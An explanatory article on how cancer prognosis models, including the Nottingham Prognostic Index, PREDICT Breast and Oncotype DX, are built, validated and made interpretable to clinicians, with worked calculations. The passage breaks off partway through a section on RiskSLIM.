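# Readable formulas and explained black boxes: how cancer prognosis models are made understandable to clinicians

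## What does a cancer prognosis model do, and what makes one readable?

A prognostic model is a rule that turns facts about a patient and a tumour into an estimated risk of a future outcome, such as death or the return of the cancer within five years. Oncologists have used such rules for decades. Some are simple enough for a doctor to work out by hand. Others are produced by machine learning and contain too many numbers for anyone to read, so their developers often add a second method that describes afterwards what seems to have driven each prediction. Statisticians, computer scientists and doctors disagree about which kind belongs in a cancer clinic, and much of the disagreement depends on fairly basic facts about what the models calculate.

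### What prognosis is for

After surgery to remove an early breast cancer, the patient and her doctors have to decide about adjuvant therapy, meaning drugs or radiotherapy given in case some cancer cells remain. Chemotherapy is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, and it makes little sense for a woman whom the operation has almost certainly cured. In *Confirmation of a prognostic index in primary breast cancer*, Todd, Dowle and colleagues (1987) found that the 11% of their Nottingham patients with the best scores survived about as well as other women of their age. They concluded that adjuvant therapy was inappropriate for these patients.

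Doctors also use prognosis to decide how closely to watch a patient after treatment. OHSU's *Cancer Survival Prediction Calculators* offers its tools as an aid to both treatment and surveillance decisions. When the outlook is poor, an estimate can prompt a conversation about the care a patient wants near the end of life, which *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions* (Lu, Swisher and colleagues, 2023) lists under advance care planning. *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* (Royston and Altman, 2013) adds that prognosis can be used to sort trial patients by severity and to allow for how ill a hospital's patients were when judging its results.

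A prognosis model does not tell clinicians what a treatment will do. Oncologists use two easily confused terms, "prognostic" and "predictive". A prognostic factor, such as tumour size, is related to how the patient will fare. *Improving the Prognostic Ability through Better Use of Standard Clinical Data* (Winzer, Buchholz and colleagues, 2016) points out that a "predictive" factor usually means one that matters for the choice of treatment. For example, the oestrogen receptor, a protein found in many breast tumours, is predictive for hormone-blocking drugs because tumours without it hardly respond to them.

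Calculating how much a patient would gain from a treatment takes both kinds of information. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter. A woman with a ten-year risk of death of 8% gains two percentage points from it, and a woman with a risk of 40% gains ten. The 8% and the 40% come from a prognostic model, but the quarter has to come from randomised trials. Adjuvant!, an early and very widely used web calculator, combined the two. According to *Internet tools to enhance breast cancer care*, it took its death risks from an American cancer registry and its treatment effects from a collaboration that pools breast cancer trials. PREDICT Breast, a later British calculator, takes the same approach.

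### A prognosis worked by hand

The score that Todd and colleagues were testing is the Nottingham Prognostic Index, or NPI, and it is about as simple as a useful model gets:

NPI = 0.2 × tumour diameter in cm + grade + node stage

Grade is a pathologist's rating, from 1 to 3, of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. Node stage also runs from 1 to 3. In the version Winzer and colleagues give, stage 1 means no cancer in the lymph nodes, stage 2 means one to three affected nodes, and stage 3 means four or more. (The 1987 version went by which nodes the cancer had reached.)

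A woman with a 2.3 cm tumour of grade 2 and two affected nodes has an index of 0.46 + 2 + 2 = 4.46. The original cut-offs were 3.4 and 5.4, so she falls in the Moderate group. Among 707 Nottingham patients, Todd and colleagues found five-year survival of 88% in the Good group, 69% in the Moderate group and 22% in the Poor group.

Later users cut the scale more finely. *Prognostic relevance and performance characteristics of serum IGFBP‐2 and PAPP‐A*, a Danish cohort study, lists six groups with their ten-year survival:

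| NPI | Group | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2.4 | Excellent | 96% |
| 2.41 to 3.4 | Good | 93% |
| 3.41 to 4.4 | Moderate I | 81% |
| 4.41 to 5.4 | Moderate II | 74% |
| 5.41 to 6.4 | Poor | 50% |
| above 6.4 | Very poor | 38% |

Our patient is in Moderate II. If her tumour had measured 2.0 cm, three millimetres less, her index would have been 4.40 and she would have been in Moderate I. That difference could matter a good deal for treatment. *Nottingham Prognostic Index Plus* describes how Nottingham treated patients diagnosed between 1986 and 1998. In Moderate II, women whose tumours lacked hormone receptors got chemotherapy if they were fit enough. In Moderate I, the protocol offered hormonal therapy, and only for receptor-positive tumours.

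A group's survival rate does not determine what will happen to any one patient in it. *Outcome after extended follow-up in a prospective study of operable breast cancer* mentions a patient with a 9.6 cm, grade 3 tumour and 12 affected nodes. Her index works out to 7.92, close to the worst score anyone gets, but she was alive and well when her doctors last saw her.

### Where the weights come from

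The weights in the NPI come from a regression on 387 women. The regression had to account for incomplete survival times, because many patients are still alive when a study ends and some joined only recently. In the second Nottingham group, of 320 women, follow-up ranged from 20 to 78 months. If a woman was still alive when her follow-up ended at 20 months, researchers know only that she survived at least that long. Statisticians call her survival time censored.

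Censoring makes simple ways of calculating survival inaccurate. Suppose 100 women have surgery and 10 die in the first two years. Another 40 then leave the study alive because they had their operations late. Of the 50 who remain, 10 die before the five-year mark. Counting the 40 as survivors gives 80% survival at five years, which is too high because some of them will have died unobserved. Excluding them gives 40 out of 60, or 67%, which is too low because it ignores the two years they did survive. The standard method calculates survival in stages. Ninety per cent survived the first two years, and 80% of those still under observation survived the next three, so the estimate for five years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. This is right only if the women who left had the same prospects as those who stayed, an assumption that the tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* makes explicit. If patients drop out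 because they are too ill to travel, the estimate will be too high.

As the stages get shorter, they lead to the hazard, the rate at which patients who have survived so far are dying at a given moment. Todd and colleagues give a rough yearly version. In each year after the first, 3% of the Good group patients alive at the start of the year died during it, compared with 7% in the Moderate group and 30% in the Poor group.

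The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, is the usual way to connect the hazard to facts about the patient:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(b·x)

Here x is the list of the patient's inputs, b holds a weight (a coefficient) for each input, and b·x is the weighted sum. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a reference patient whose sum is zero, and it can vary over time in any way. The exponential turns the sum into a multiplier of that hazard. Adding 0.7 to a patient's sum roughly doubles her hazard, since exp(0.7) is about 2, whether in the first month or the fifth year. This assumption that the multiplier stays constant over time is called proportional hazards, and it does not always hold. In the follow-up study that included the woman with 12 affected nodes, the effects of grade and hormone receptors changed with time.

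The NPI is a Cox model with rescaled and rounded coefficients. The original coefficients were 0.17 for tumour size, 0.76 for node stage and 0.82 for grade. Dividing all three by 0.8 gives 0.21, 0.95 and 1.03, which round to 0.2, 1 and 1. Dividing every coefficient by the same number doesn't change how patients are ranked. Because the divisor was 0.8, one extra NPI point adds about 0.8 to the Cox sum, which multiplies the hazard of death by roughly 2.2.

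### From coefficients to a survival figure

Patients want to know their chance of being alive, and a hazard is no answer to that. The conversion needs the baseline survival curve S₀(t), which gives the reference patient's chance of getting past time t:

S(t|x) = S₀(t) raised to the power exp(b·x)

Royston and Altman supply everything needed to try this. They fitted a Cox model to 1,546 women in Rotterdam whose breast cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The outcome was recurrence-free survival, meaning the woman is alive and the cancer has not come back. Their reference is the average patient, and their formula for the baseline curve gives her a chance of about 0.44 of recurrence-free survival at five years.

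Suppose a woman with four affected nodes, a tumour of 2 cm or less and no hormonal treatment is exactly at the average. Her sum is 0, exp(0) is 1, and her chance of being alive and free of recurrence at five years is 44%. A second woman matches her in age, menopausal status and receptor level, but has nine affected nodes and a tumour between 2 and 5 cm across. The larger tumour adds 0.23. The node term is −1.74 divided by the square root of the number of nodes, or −0.87 for four nodes and −0.58 for nine, so the extra nodes add 0.29. Her sum is therefore 0.52, and exp(0.52) is 1.68. Raising 0.44 to the power 1.68 gives 0.25, so her chance is about 25%.

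The same model has a coefficient of −0.35 for hormonal treatment, and including it raises the second woman's figure to 38%. The extra 13 points don't measure what the treatment would do for her. The data came from a tumour bank, and doctors had chosen whom to treat, so treated and untreated women may have differed in ways the model doesn't account for. Winzer and colleagues say their own registry data cannot yield unbiased estimates of treatment effects.

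Cox's method estimates the coefficients without estimating the baseline, and medical papers almost never print a baseline survival curve. A reader who has only the coefficients can work out that one woman's hazard is 1.68 times another's, but not either woman's chance of survival.

A nomogram gets round this by drawing the whole calculation on paper. *Nomograms in Oncology* (Balachandran, Gonen and colleagues, 2015) describes these charts as common tools for estimating prognosis and attributes their appeal to the single numerical probability they give for an individual. Each input has its own ruled line. The user finds the patient's value on each line, reads the points directly above it, adds up the points, and finds the survival probability below the total. The points are the terms of b·x on a more convenient scale, and the survival axis at the bottom already includes the baseline.

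*Development and validation of a prognostic model of resectable small-cell lung cancer* works through one case. A 65-year-old woman gets 58.75 points for her age, 31.5 for the extent of the tumour and 59.75 for the stage of her lymph nodes. She gets another 38 because more than 1% of the nodes examined contained cancer. Her sex, type of operation and chemotherapy each score zero. Her total is 188, which corresponds on the axes below to a 78% chance of surviving one year, 44% for three years and 32% for five.

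### Judging whether the number is any good

A prognosis model can correctly rank patients by risk but still misestimate how high each patient's risk is, so statisticians measure the ranking and the accuracy of the risk estimates separately.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure for survival data is the C-index, the share of usable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Take four patients:

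| Patient | Predicted five-year risk of death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | died in year 1 |
| B | 40% | died in year 4 |
| C | 30% | died in year 3 |
| D | 10% | left the study alive after year 2 |

The four patients make six pairs. The model ranks all three pairs that include A correctly, because A had the highest predicted risk and died first. It ranks B and C incorrectly, because C died sooner despite having a lower predicted risk. The pairs B–D and C–D are unusable because D left before B or C died, so nobody knows who lived longer. Three correct pairs out of four give a C-index of 0.75. For a yes-or-no outcome, the corresponding measure is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones). It equals the chance that a patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than chance and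 1 is perfect. The Rotterdam model scored 0.673, which Royston and Altman call modest but not unusual for this kind of problem.

Calibration is how well a model's predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should have the event. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for 100 women and a 40% risk for another 100, and then 10 die in the first group and 20 in the second. The model ranked the groups correctly, but its predicted risks were twice as high as they should have been. Halving every prediction would fix this without changing the C-index, which depends only on ranking, so the C-index can't detect the error.

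*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart disease models on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110. Cancer tools have calibration problems too. *Communicating prognosis to women with early breast cancer* reports that the Adjuvant! calculator overestimated ten-year survival by 5.54 percentage points in a test on 1,065 patients in Oxford.

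Royston and Altman think poor discrimination is arguably the worse failing, because a statistician can recalibrate a model but cannot correct how it ranks patients. That seems right for someone choosing which model to develop further, but later recalibration does little for a patient today, who may accept or refuse chemotherapy because of one number. Researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination, as Van Calster and colleagues complained in 2019. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for heart surgery, makes the same complaint about machine learning.

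Both measures are likely to look too good when developers compute them on the patients used to build the model, because the model has partly fitted chance patterns in that group. External validation addresses this by testing the finished model on patients from another place or time. When Royston and Altman tested the Rotterdam model on 686 women from a German trial, its C-index fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. Todd and colleagues had already tested the NPI on the next 320 women at their own hospital, and the survival curves in each risk group closely matched the earlier ones. That was an easier test because the surgeon and pathologist were the same. Many models have not had even that much testing. *Prognostic models for breast cancer*, a systematic review, found that only 17 had undergone external validation.

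A model that passes a test once may not stay accurate. The Moderate group of 1987 had 69% survival at five years, while in the later six-group table the worse half of that band has 74% survival at *ten* years. *The Nottingham Prognostic Index* (Fong, Evans and colleagues, 2012) followed Welsh women who had attended breast screening between 1998 and 2001. Even in the worst of its four NPI categories, 88% were alive after five years. The comparison with Nottingham's 22% is rough, because the categories differ and screening catches cancers early. Women in higher categories still did worse in Wales, so the ranking has held up, but the survival figures attached to it are badly out of date. The women in the 1987 paper had a simple mastectomy and no adjuvant drugs.

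### What makes a model readable

Everything so far applies to any prognostic model, but a person can also follow the NPI from its inputs to its output. Such a model is interpretable by design. The NPI is also a readable formula, which means that someone can print all of it and work it out by hand or with a calculator. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the best-known polemic for interpretable models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. For ordinary tables of data, though, she treats a small number of inputs as a useful yardstick, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

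Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by its owner. Her main example of a secret one is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Publishing a function would end the secrecy, but a neural network with a million weights would still be too complicated to understand.

For models like that, developers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output after training. One simple method shuffles the values of a single input among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions get. Others, such as SHAP, assign each input a contribution to one patient's prediction. These explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not correctly describe what the model computes. The NPI avoids this problem because its formula shows exactly how the score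 is calculated.

Researchers in this field disagree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, use "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for post-hoc methods. Lu and colleagues define explainability as the ability to describe a model's parts and interpretability as the ability to understand its reasoning. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that even the most complex network remains explainable, but that complexity makes the explanation harder to understand.

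"Transparent" can mean at least three things: that a model's formula is public, that a person can follow it, or that a person can see why it should hold. People switch between these meanings without noticing, though a formula can easily be public and still be too hard for a person to follow.

A random forest, for example, is built from decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. Lu and colleagues built a single tree to tell malignant breast lumps from benign ones. It calls a lump malignant if two particular measurements of its cells both score 2 or more, a rule anyone can follow. A random forest combines the answers of many such trees, often hundreds, each grown on a slightly different sample of the data. Even if its developers published every tree and a reader went through them all, the reader would still not know, according to Lu and colleagues, which inputs drive the predictions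 or in which direction.

Understanding why a formula should hold is a further step, and it is easier for some formulas than others. The NPI is fairly easy to understand in this way, because a pathologist would expect a large tumour, abnormal-looking cells and spread to the lymph nodes to worsen prognosis even before seeing any data. But the formula also treats one step of grade as equal to five centimetres of tumour diameter, which comes from the records of 387 women in Nottingham rather than from any theory of cancer. The Rotterdam model is harder to understand. Age enters it twice, once cubed and once as the cube multiplied by its own logarithm, with a weight of 9.13 on the second term. A doctor with a calculator can work this out correctly every time without knowing why it should be true.

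## What can a physician check when the formula is published?

A doctor with a published formula can recalculate a patient's risk, compare each weight with what she knows about the disease, look for facts the formula leaves out, and find out which patients supplied the data. Researchers elsewhere can test the formula on their own patients and correct it. PREDICT Breast is a good example because its developers have published their equations and revised them several times after other teams found errors.

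PREDICT went online in 2011. *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs of version 3.1. The user enters the patient's age, whether she smokes, the size and grade of the tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes, and whether screening or symptoms led to the diagnosis. The remaining inputs are laboratory results for the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor, HER2 (a growth receptor that some drugs target) and Ki-67 (a marker of dividing cells).

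### Recalculating one patient's risk

*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) gives the weights for PREDICT version 3.0, which consists of three Cox models. Two estimate the risk of dying of breast cancer, one for ER-positive and one for ER-negative tumours, and the third estimates the risk of dying of other causes.

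The woman whose Nottingham index came to 4.46 had a 2.3 cm, grade 2 tumour and two affected nodes. Suppose she is 60, her tumour is ER-positive, and she went to her doctor with a lump in 2017.

| Input | Term in the formula | Her value |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60 | 0.196 × a^(−0.5) + 2.929 × a², where a = (age − 24)/100 | 0.71 |
| Tumour of 23 mm | 2.274 × (1 − exp(−size/20)) | 1.55 |
| Two affected nodes | 0.672 × log(nodes + 1) | 0.74 |
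| Grade 2 | 0.705 × (grade − 1) | 0.71 |
| Found through symptoms | −0.320 if found by screening | 0 |
| Diagnosis in 2017 | −0.048 × (year − 2000) | −0.82 |

Her sum is 2.89, and exp(2.89) is about 18. The baseline equation gives the reference patient a 0.9974 chance of not dying of breast cancer within ten years. Raising that to the power 18 gives 0.954, so her risk is 4.6%. Hormone therapy subtracts 0.386 from the sum, which lowers her risk to 3.2%. Adding chemotherapy subtracts another 0.248 and lowers it to 2.5%, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. The Cambridge Breast Unit usually advises against chemotherapy when the ten-year gain is below 3 points.

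A physician who does the sum by hand can also find a misprint. The paper's table of weights gives tumour size in centimetres, but the term as printed there works only in millimetres. The text gives the term with a divisor of 2, which is right for centimetres. A physician who trusted the table's label and entered 2.3 would get a risk of 1.3%, less than a third of the correct figure.

The table has no weights for HER2, Ki-67, the progesterone receptor or smoking, so nobody can fully reproduce the website's output from it. PREDICT is only just a readable formula, because a reader needs the program code, which the developers have put online. Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (*PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, 2026) wrote their own script from that code and compared its results with the website's on a few test cases.

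### Comparing the weights with clinical knowledge

Most of the coefficients have the sign an oncologist would expect. Larger tumours, more affected nodes and higher grades raise the risk. The formula also shows that one step of grade doubles the hazard in ER-positive disease but multiplies it by only 1.4 in ER-negative disease.

In Grootes and colleagues' ER-positive patients, the best-fitting curve showed risk rising with tumour size to a peak at 7.4 cm and then falling, so that a 12 cm tumour would have been less dangerous than a 7 cm one. They thought this unlikely and replaced the curve with one that levels off. They acknowledged that the fall could be real, because a tumour that grows very large without spreading may be less aggressive by nature. But only 414 of the ER-positive patients had tumours above 7.5 cm, and 80 of them had died of breast cancer, too few to establish the curve's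 shape. Their decision seems medically sensible, but it rests on a prior belief about cancer, and this kind of check can also reject a true finding because it is surprising.

A physician can also check the age term. In ER-positive disease the hazard is lowest at about 43. It is 1.3 times as high at 30 and four times as high at 25. Doctors know that very young women tend to do worse, but it is hard to believe that five years make that much difference. At 24 the formula gives no result because it divides by zero.

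Few clinicians examine a model this closely. For *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Binuya, Linn and colleagues interviewed 16 Dutch breast cancer clinicians and surveyed 146. Most wanted clear definitions of a model's inputs and outputs, and few cared about its exact specification. One saw no need to look into the statistics behind a tool if many doctors used it.

### Missing facts and missing patients

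A physician can see what a formula omits without doing any mathematics. PREDICT has no input for comorbidity, meaning the patient's other illnesses, because the English cancer registry did not record it. A clinician whom Binuya and colleagues interviewed had noticed this and said of PREDICT that "for someone with more comorbidity it doesn't work".

Wolbink and colleagues measured how much the gap matters. They ran version 3.1 on 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over who had surgery for breast cancer. On average it predicted that 60.3% would be alive after ten years, and 48.2% were. The error grew with the number of other illnesses:

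| Other illnesses | Predicted ten-year survival | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 61.8% |
| One | 60.6% | 48.8% |
| Two | 59.4% | 45.2% |
| Three | 57.8% | 34.2% |
| Four | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| Five or more | 54.2% | 12.7% |

The registry had this information for only half the women and had no data on smoking, so the researchers entered everyone as a non-smoker. When they entered everyone as a smoker, the average error fell from 12.1 points to 7.9. Grootes and colleagues had written that such gaps in the data would probably weaken discrimination but not affect calibration. In older Dutch women, discrimination was moderate (AUC 0.76) and calibration was poor. An oncologist who relied on these figures would overestimate what an ill 80-year-old could gain from chemotherapy.

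A physician can just as easily look up which patients the model was built on. Version 3.0 uses data from women aged 25 to 85 with tumours of at most 20 cm, no more than 20 affected nodes and no distant spread. Only 44% of the 372,110 registry records were complete, and the developers built the model on 35,474 of the complete ones, all from the east of England. Verheul and colleagues add that the developers left out women who had chemotherapy before surgery, a growing group, and that PREDICT does not yet cover newer drugs such as CDK4/6 inhibitors.

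### Testing and correcting the formula

Inspection could not have revealed PREDICT's largest error. Version 2.2 rested on women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival had improved since then. A reader could see the dates and worry about them, but only a count of deaths could show how far off the predictions were. Grootes and colleagues made that count in English regions that had not supplied the data for the model:

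| Patients | Breast cancer deaths within ten years | Predicted by 2.2 | Predicted by 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, ER-negative | 810 | 1,022 | 807 |
| West Midlands, ER-positive | 1,509 | 2,040 | 1,600 |
| Other regions, ER-negative | 1,789 | 2,533 | 1,715 |
| Other regions, ER-positive | 2,865 | 4,472 | 2,963 |

The two versions rank patients almost equally well. In the West Midlands, the ten-year AUC was 0.782 for version 2.2 and 0.795 for version 3.0. But the change in predicted risk could affect many patients' treatment. Version 2.2 put 10,053 West Midlands women at medium or high risk, which would have made them candidates for chemotherapy. Version 3.0 moves 3,821 of them to low risk.

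The first version of PREDICT underestimated breast cancer deaths in women under 40, according to Candido Dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues (2017) in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model*. They refitted the model to take account of age, but the correction seems to have gone too far. Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, found that version 2.2 overestimated ten-year mortality in Swedish women aged 40 or younger, with an average error of 9.75 percentage points. Version 3.0 cut the error to 5.10 points but still overestimated the risk of women in high-risk groups. The ten-year figures include only the 726 women who had been followed for long enough.

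Version 3.1 performs well across whole populations. Verheul and colleagues tested it on 221,636 Dutch and 84,928 Swedish patients. Its calibration was close to perfect in Sweden, and it slightly underestimated mortality in the Netherlands. The predictions were accurate even for Swedish women over 70, so the Dutch result for older women does not hold everywhere.

A model's predictions can be accurate on average but much too high for some patients and much too low for others. Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, split 101,282 Dutch patients into 36 subgroups. Overall, version 3.1 predicted that 78.7% would survive ten years, and 76.8% did. Among women over 75 with stage II, ER-positive, HER2-negative cancer, it predicted 46.0% survival, but only 33.8% survived. Among women aged 50 to 75 with stage III, ER-negative,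 HER2-positive cancer, it predicted 44.6% survival, but 64.6% survived. Version 2.2 was more accurate for most women over 75.

A Cox model that ranks patients well but gets their overall risk wrong is easy to repair. *Multidimensional Machine Learning Personalized Prognostic Model in an Early Invasive Breast Cancer* describes a test of PREDICT on 602 Chinese patients. PREDICT ranked them well but predicted 80.6 breast cancer deaths within five years, when there were 27. A hospital with such patients could multiply the baseline hazard by about a third and leave every weight unchanged. Its statisticians would then have to check the repaired model on new patients.

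None of this testing requires a readable formula, because a hospital can validate and recalibrate any model it can run. Publishing the formula lets outsiders run the model without anyone's permission, although Vreven, Verheul, Lundgren and their colleagues all got the code from Paul Pharoah, one of PREDICT's developers. Pharoah also co-authored the studies by Vreven, Verheul and their colleagues, which makes them less independent than the one by Lundgren and colleagues. The developers are still revising PREDICT. In *PREDICT breast v4.0*, a 2025 preprint, they refitted the model on a random half of 172,208 British patients and tested it on the other half, where calibration and discrimination were slightly better than for version 3.1.

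### A public formula with a private measurement

Oncotype DX is a commercial test that measures the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumour and turns them into a recurrence score from 0 to 100. Doctors use it to decide who can safely skip chemotherapy. Five of the genes serve as a reference for the other 16. The formula has been public since 2004, and *The EstroGene2.0 database for endocrine therapy response and resistance in breast cancer* writes out its weights:

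raw score = 0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × ER group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

The last three terms are single genes. A physician can check the signs here as easily as in PREDICT. Genes for cell division raise the score, and genes linked to the oestrogen receptor lower it. The sizes are also easy to interpret, because one unit of expression is roughly a doubling of the gene's RNA, as Habel, Shak and colleagues (2006) explain in *A population-based study of tumor gene expression*. The final score multiplies the raw one by 20, so a tumour with twice the proliferation activity scores about 21 points higher, provided that activity is above the minimum the formula sets for that group.

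But a physician can't recalculate a patient's score, because the report gives only the total and separate values for ER, the progesterone receptor and HER2, leaving out the other 13 genes. In *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer recurrence score resists inter-assay reproducibility* (2019), Schildgen, Warm and colleagues tried to calculate scores themselves at a hospital in Cologne. They measured the same genes with a commercial kit in 32 tumours that already had an official score, then applied the published formula. Their scores did not correlate with the official ones, which they attributed to missing information, including how much RNA the company uses and exactly how it adjusts the raw measurements.

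Their own kit was probably partly at fault. It found no ER activity in 28% of the tumours, although tissue staining had shown all of them to be ER-positive, and in six samples it detected none of the proliferation genes, which carry the largest weight. But other researchers have also had to adapt the formula. In *Computational approaches to support comparative analysis of multiparametric tests*, the team dropped one gene that its equipment could not detect and changed some of the weights to get the best fit.

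Outsiders can test a finished score's predictions just as well when its formula is secret as when it is published. Habel and colleagues compared 220 women who had died of breast cancer with 570 matched women who had not. The company, Genomic Health, measured the genes without knowing who had died, and researchers at the health insurer Kaiser Permanente did the statistics. Among women with ER-positive tumours who took the hormone drug tamoxifen, the ten-year risk of dying of breast cancer was 2.8% in the low-score group and 15.5% in the high-score group, which is good evidence for the score.

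### What the weights do not mean

A weight may reflect something that accompanies an input rather than the effect of changing it. PREDICT subtracts 0.320 if screening found the tumour, which lowers the hazard by 27%. This weight mostly reflects the tendency of screening to find slow-growing tumours, since screening does not make a given tumour less dangerous. The weight for the year of diagnosis stands for improvements in care that Grootes and colleagues could not identify. Their data end in 2017, but a user who entered 2026 would get a hazard a third lower than in 2017, on the assumption that the trend had continued.

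PREDICT's treatment weights do describe effects, because they come from randomised trials. The developers held them fixed while estimating the rest, but the printed equation does not distinguish them from the other weights.

Even the sign of a weight depends on which other inputs are in the model. Suppose surgeons examine many lymph nodes in 100 women and few in another 100:

| | Few cancerous nodes | Many cancerous nodes | All |
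|---|---|---|---|
| Few nodes examined | 16 of 80 die (20%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) | 26% |
| Many nodes examined | 3 of 20 die (15%) | 36 of 80 die (45%) | 39% |

A model with only the number of nodes examined would give it a positive weight, because 39% is more than 26%. Adding the number of cancerous nodes makes that weight negative, because within each column the women with more nodes examined do better. Both models are correct, but a doctor who saw only the second might reject it because "more nodes examined" seemed to have the wrong sign, or might conclude that examining more nodes saves lives. Neither conclusion would be justified. When two inputs are near-duplicates, the data determine little more than their combined weight, so the individual weights can change a lot from one sample of patients to the next.

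Past treatment also affects the numbers. Wolbink and colleagues explain that the baseline in version 3.0 reflected average outcomes among women, many of whom had received treatment. Version 3.1 corrects for this, which raises the predicted mortality and therefore the predicted benefit of treatment, so the 0.7 points in the worked example are too low. The correction may be incomplete, since Vreven and colleagues found that version 3.1 still overestimated ten-year survival by 6.7 points among Dutch women who had no adjuvant therapy. Oncotype DX has a related problem. Its main early study included only women who took tamoxifen, and *The Health Outcome*, a note from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, points out that the genes might reflect the course of the disease, the response to tamoxifen, or both.

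### When an accurate model does harm

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues took the problem of past treatment further in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). They showed mathematically that a model can predict well both before and after doctors start using it, and still make patients worse off.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Suppose a hospital has always given it to all of these patients. Researchers build a model from the records and find that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital decides to stop giving these patients radiotherapy, because it is burdensome and seems to do them little good. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients who need it most.

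An example with invented numbers shows why nobody would notice the harm. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 30 of the second die within six months, and the model's AUC is 0.65. If the hospital stops treating the first group, 80 of them die instead of 60. The model appears to improve, with its AUC rising to 0.75, because growth rate now separates the patients who die from those who survive more sharply.

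A calibration check would show a problem here, since the model predicted 60 deaths and there were 80. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because its use has not changed outcomes. A useful model should lose some calibration as doctors act on it. If they give high-risk patients better treatment, fewer will die than the model predicted. So physicians can't tell whether a change in calibration is good or bad without knowing what caused it.

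The radiotherapy model would pass every check in this section. It has one input with a plausible sign, anyone can calculate its prediction, and it would validate well in another hospital that treats everyone. It is flawed because it contains no information about what happens without radiotherapy. PREDICT is safer in this respect because it takes treatment effects from trials and doctors use it to offer more treatment to women at higher risk.

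### What authors should disclose

Most of these checks are possible only if the authors report enough. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline by Gary Collins and colleagues, lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should cover, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. Authors should give the source and dates of their data, who was eligible, what treatments patients received, how they chose the sample size and how they handled missing values. They should report performance with confidence intervals and say how it varies between groups. They should describe the model in full and say how others can access it.

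PROBAST+AI, published in 2025 by Karel Moons and colleagues, is for people who review studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it, in four areas: participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the study fits the patients they have in mind. A paper that honestly reports a weak analysis can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still do badly on PROBAST+AI.

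*Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025) checked 45 recent papers, a third of them on prognosis, against the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. All described their data sources and defined their predictors, but 93% did not explain how to get the code, 93% did not compare the key predictors in the development and test data, and 96% did not report how performance varied between groups. On a related checklist, 98% gave no sample size calculation. Most of the missing items are ones an outsider would need to repeat the work or to find the patients for whom a model fails.

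The same review used the older PROBAST tool and rated 89% of the studies as having a low overall risk of bias. That figure is hard to accept, because under PROBAST's rules a study is low-risk overall only if it is low-risk in all four areas. The reviewers found the risk unclear for predictors in 29% of the papers, so at most 71% could have qualified. By contrast, Tom Hueting and colleagues judged most of 922 breast cancer prediction models to be at high risk of bias in 2022.

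## How are readable prognostic models built from data?

A developer building a readable model must first choose its form, because the form determines what a computer searches for. The main choices are a points score, a decision tree, a set of curves and an equation.

### Points scores

The Nottingham Prognostic Index, like many clinical scores, was made by fitting a regression, rescaling the weights and rounding them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show in *FasterRisk* how this method can go wrong. Suppose a regression gives six inputs the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three inputs and gives the first the same weight as the second. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions, but there are infinitely many possible multipliers. Rounding each weight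 separately is also risky, because rounding one up can make it better to round another down.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, skips the rounding and searches directly among whole-number weights. It looks for the weights λ that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ λ·xᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs used)

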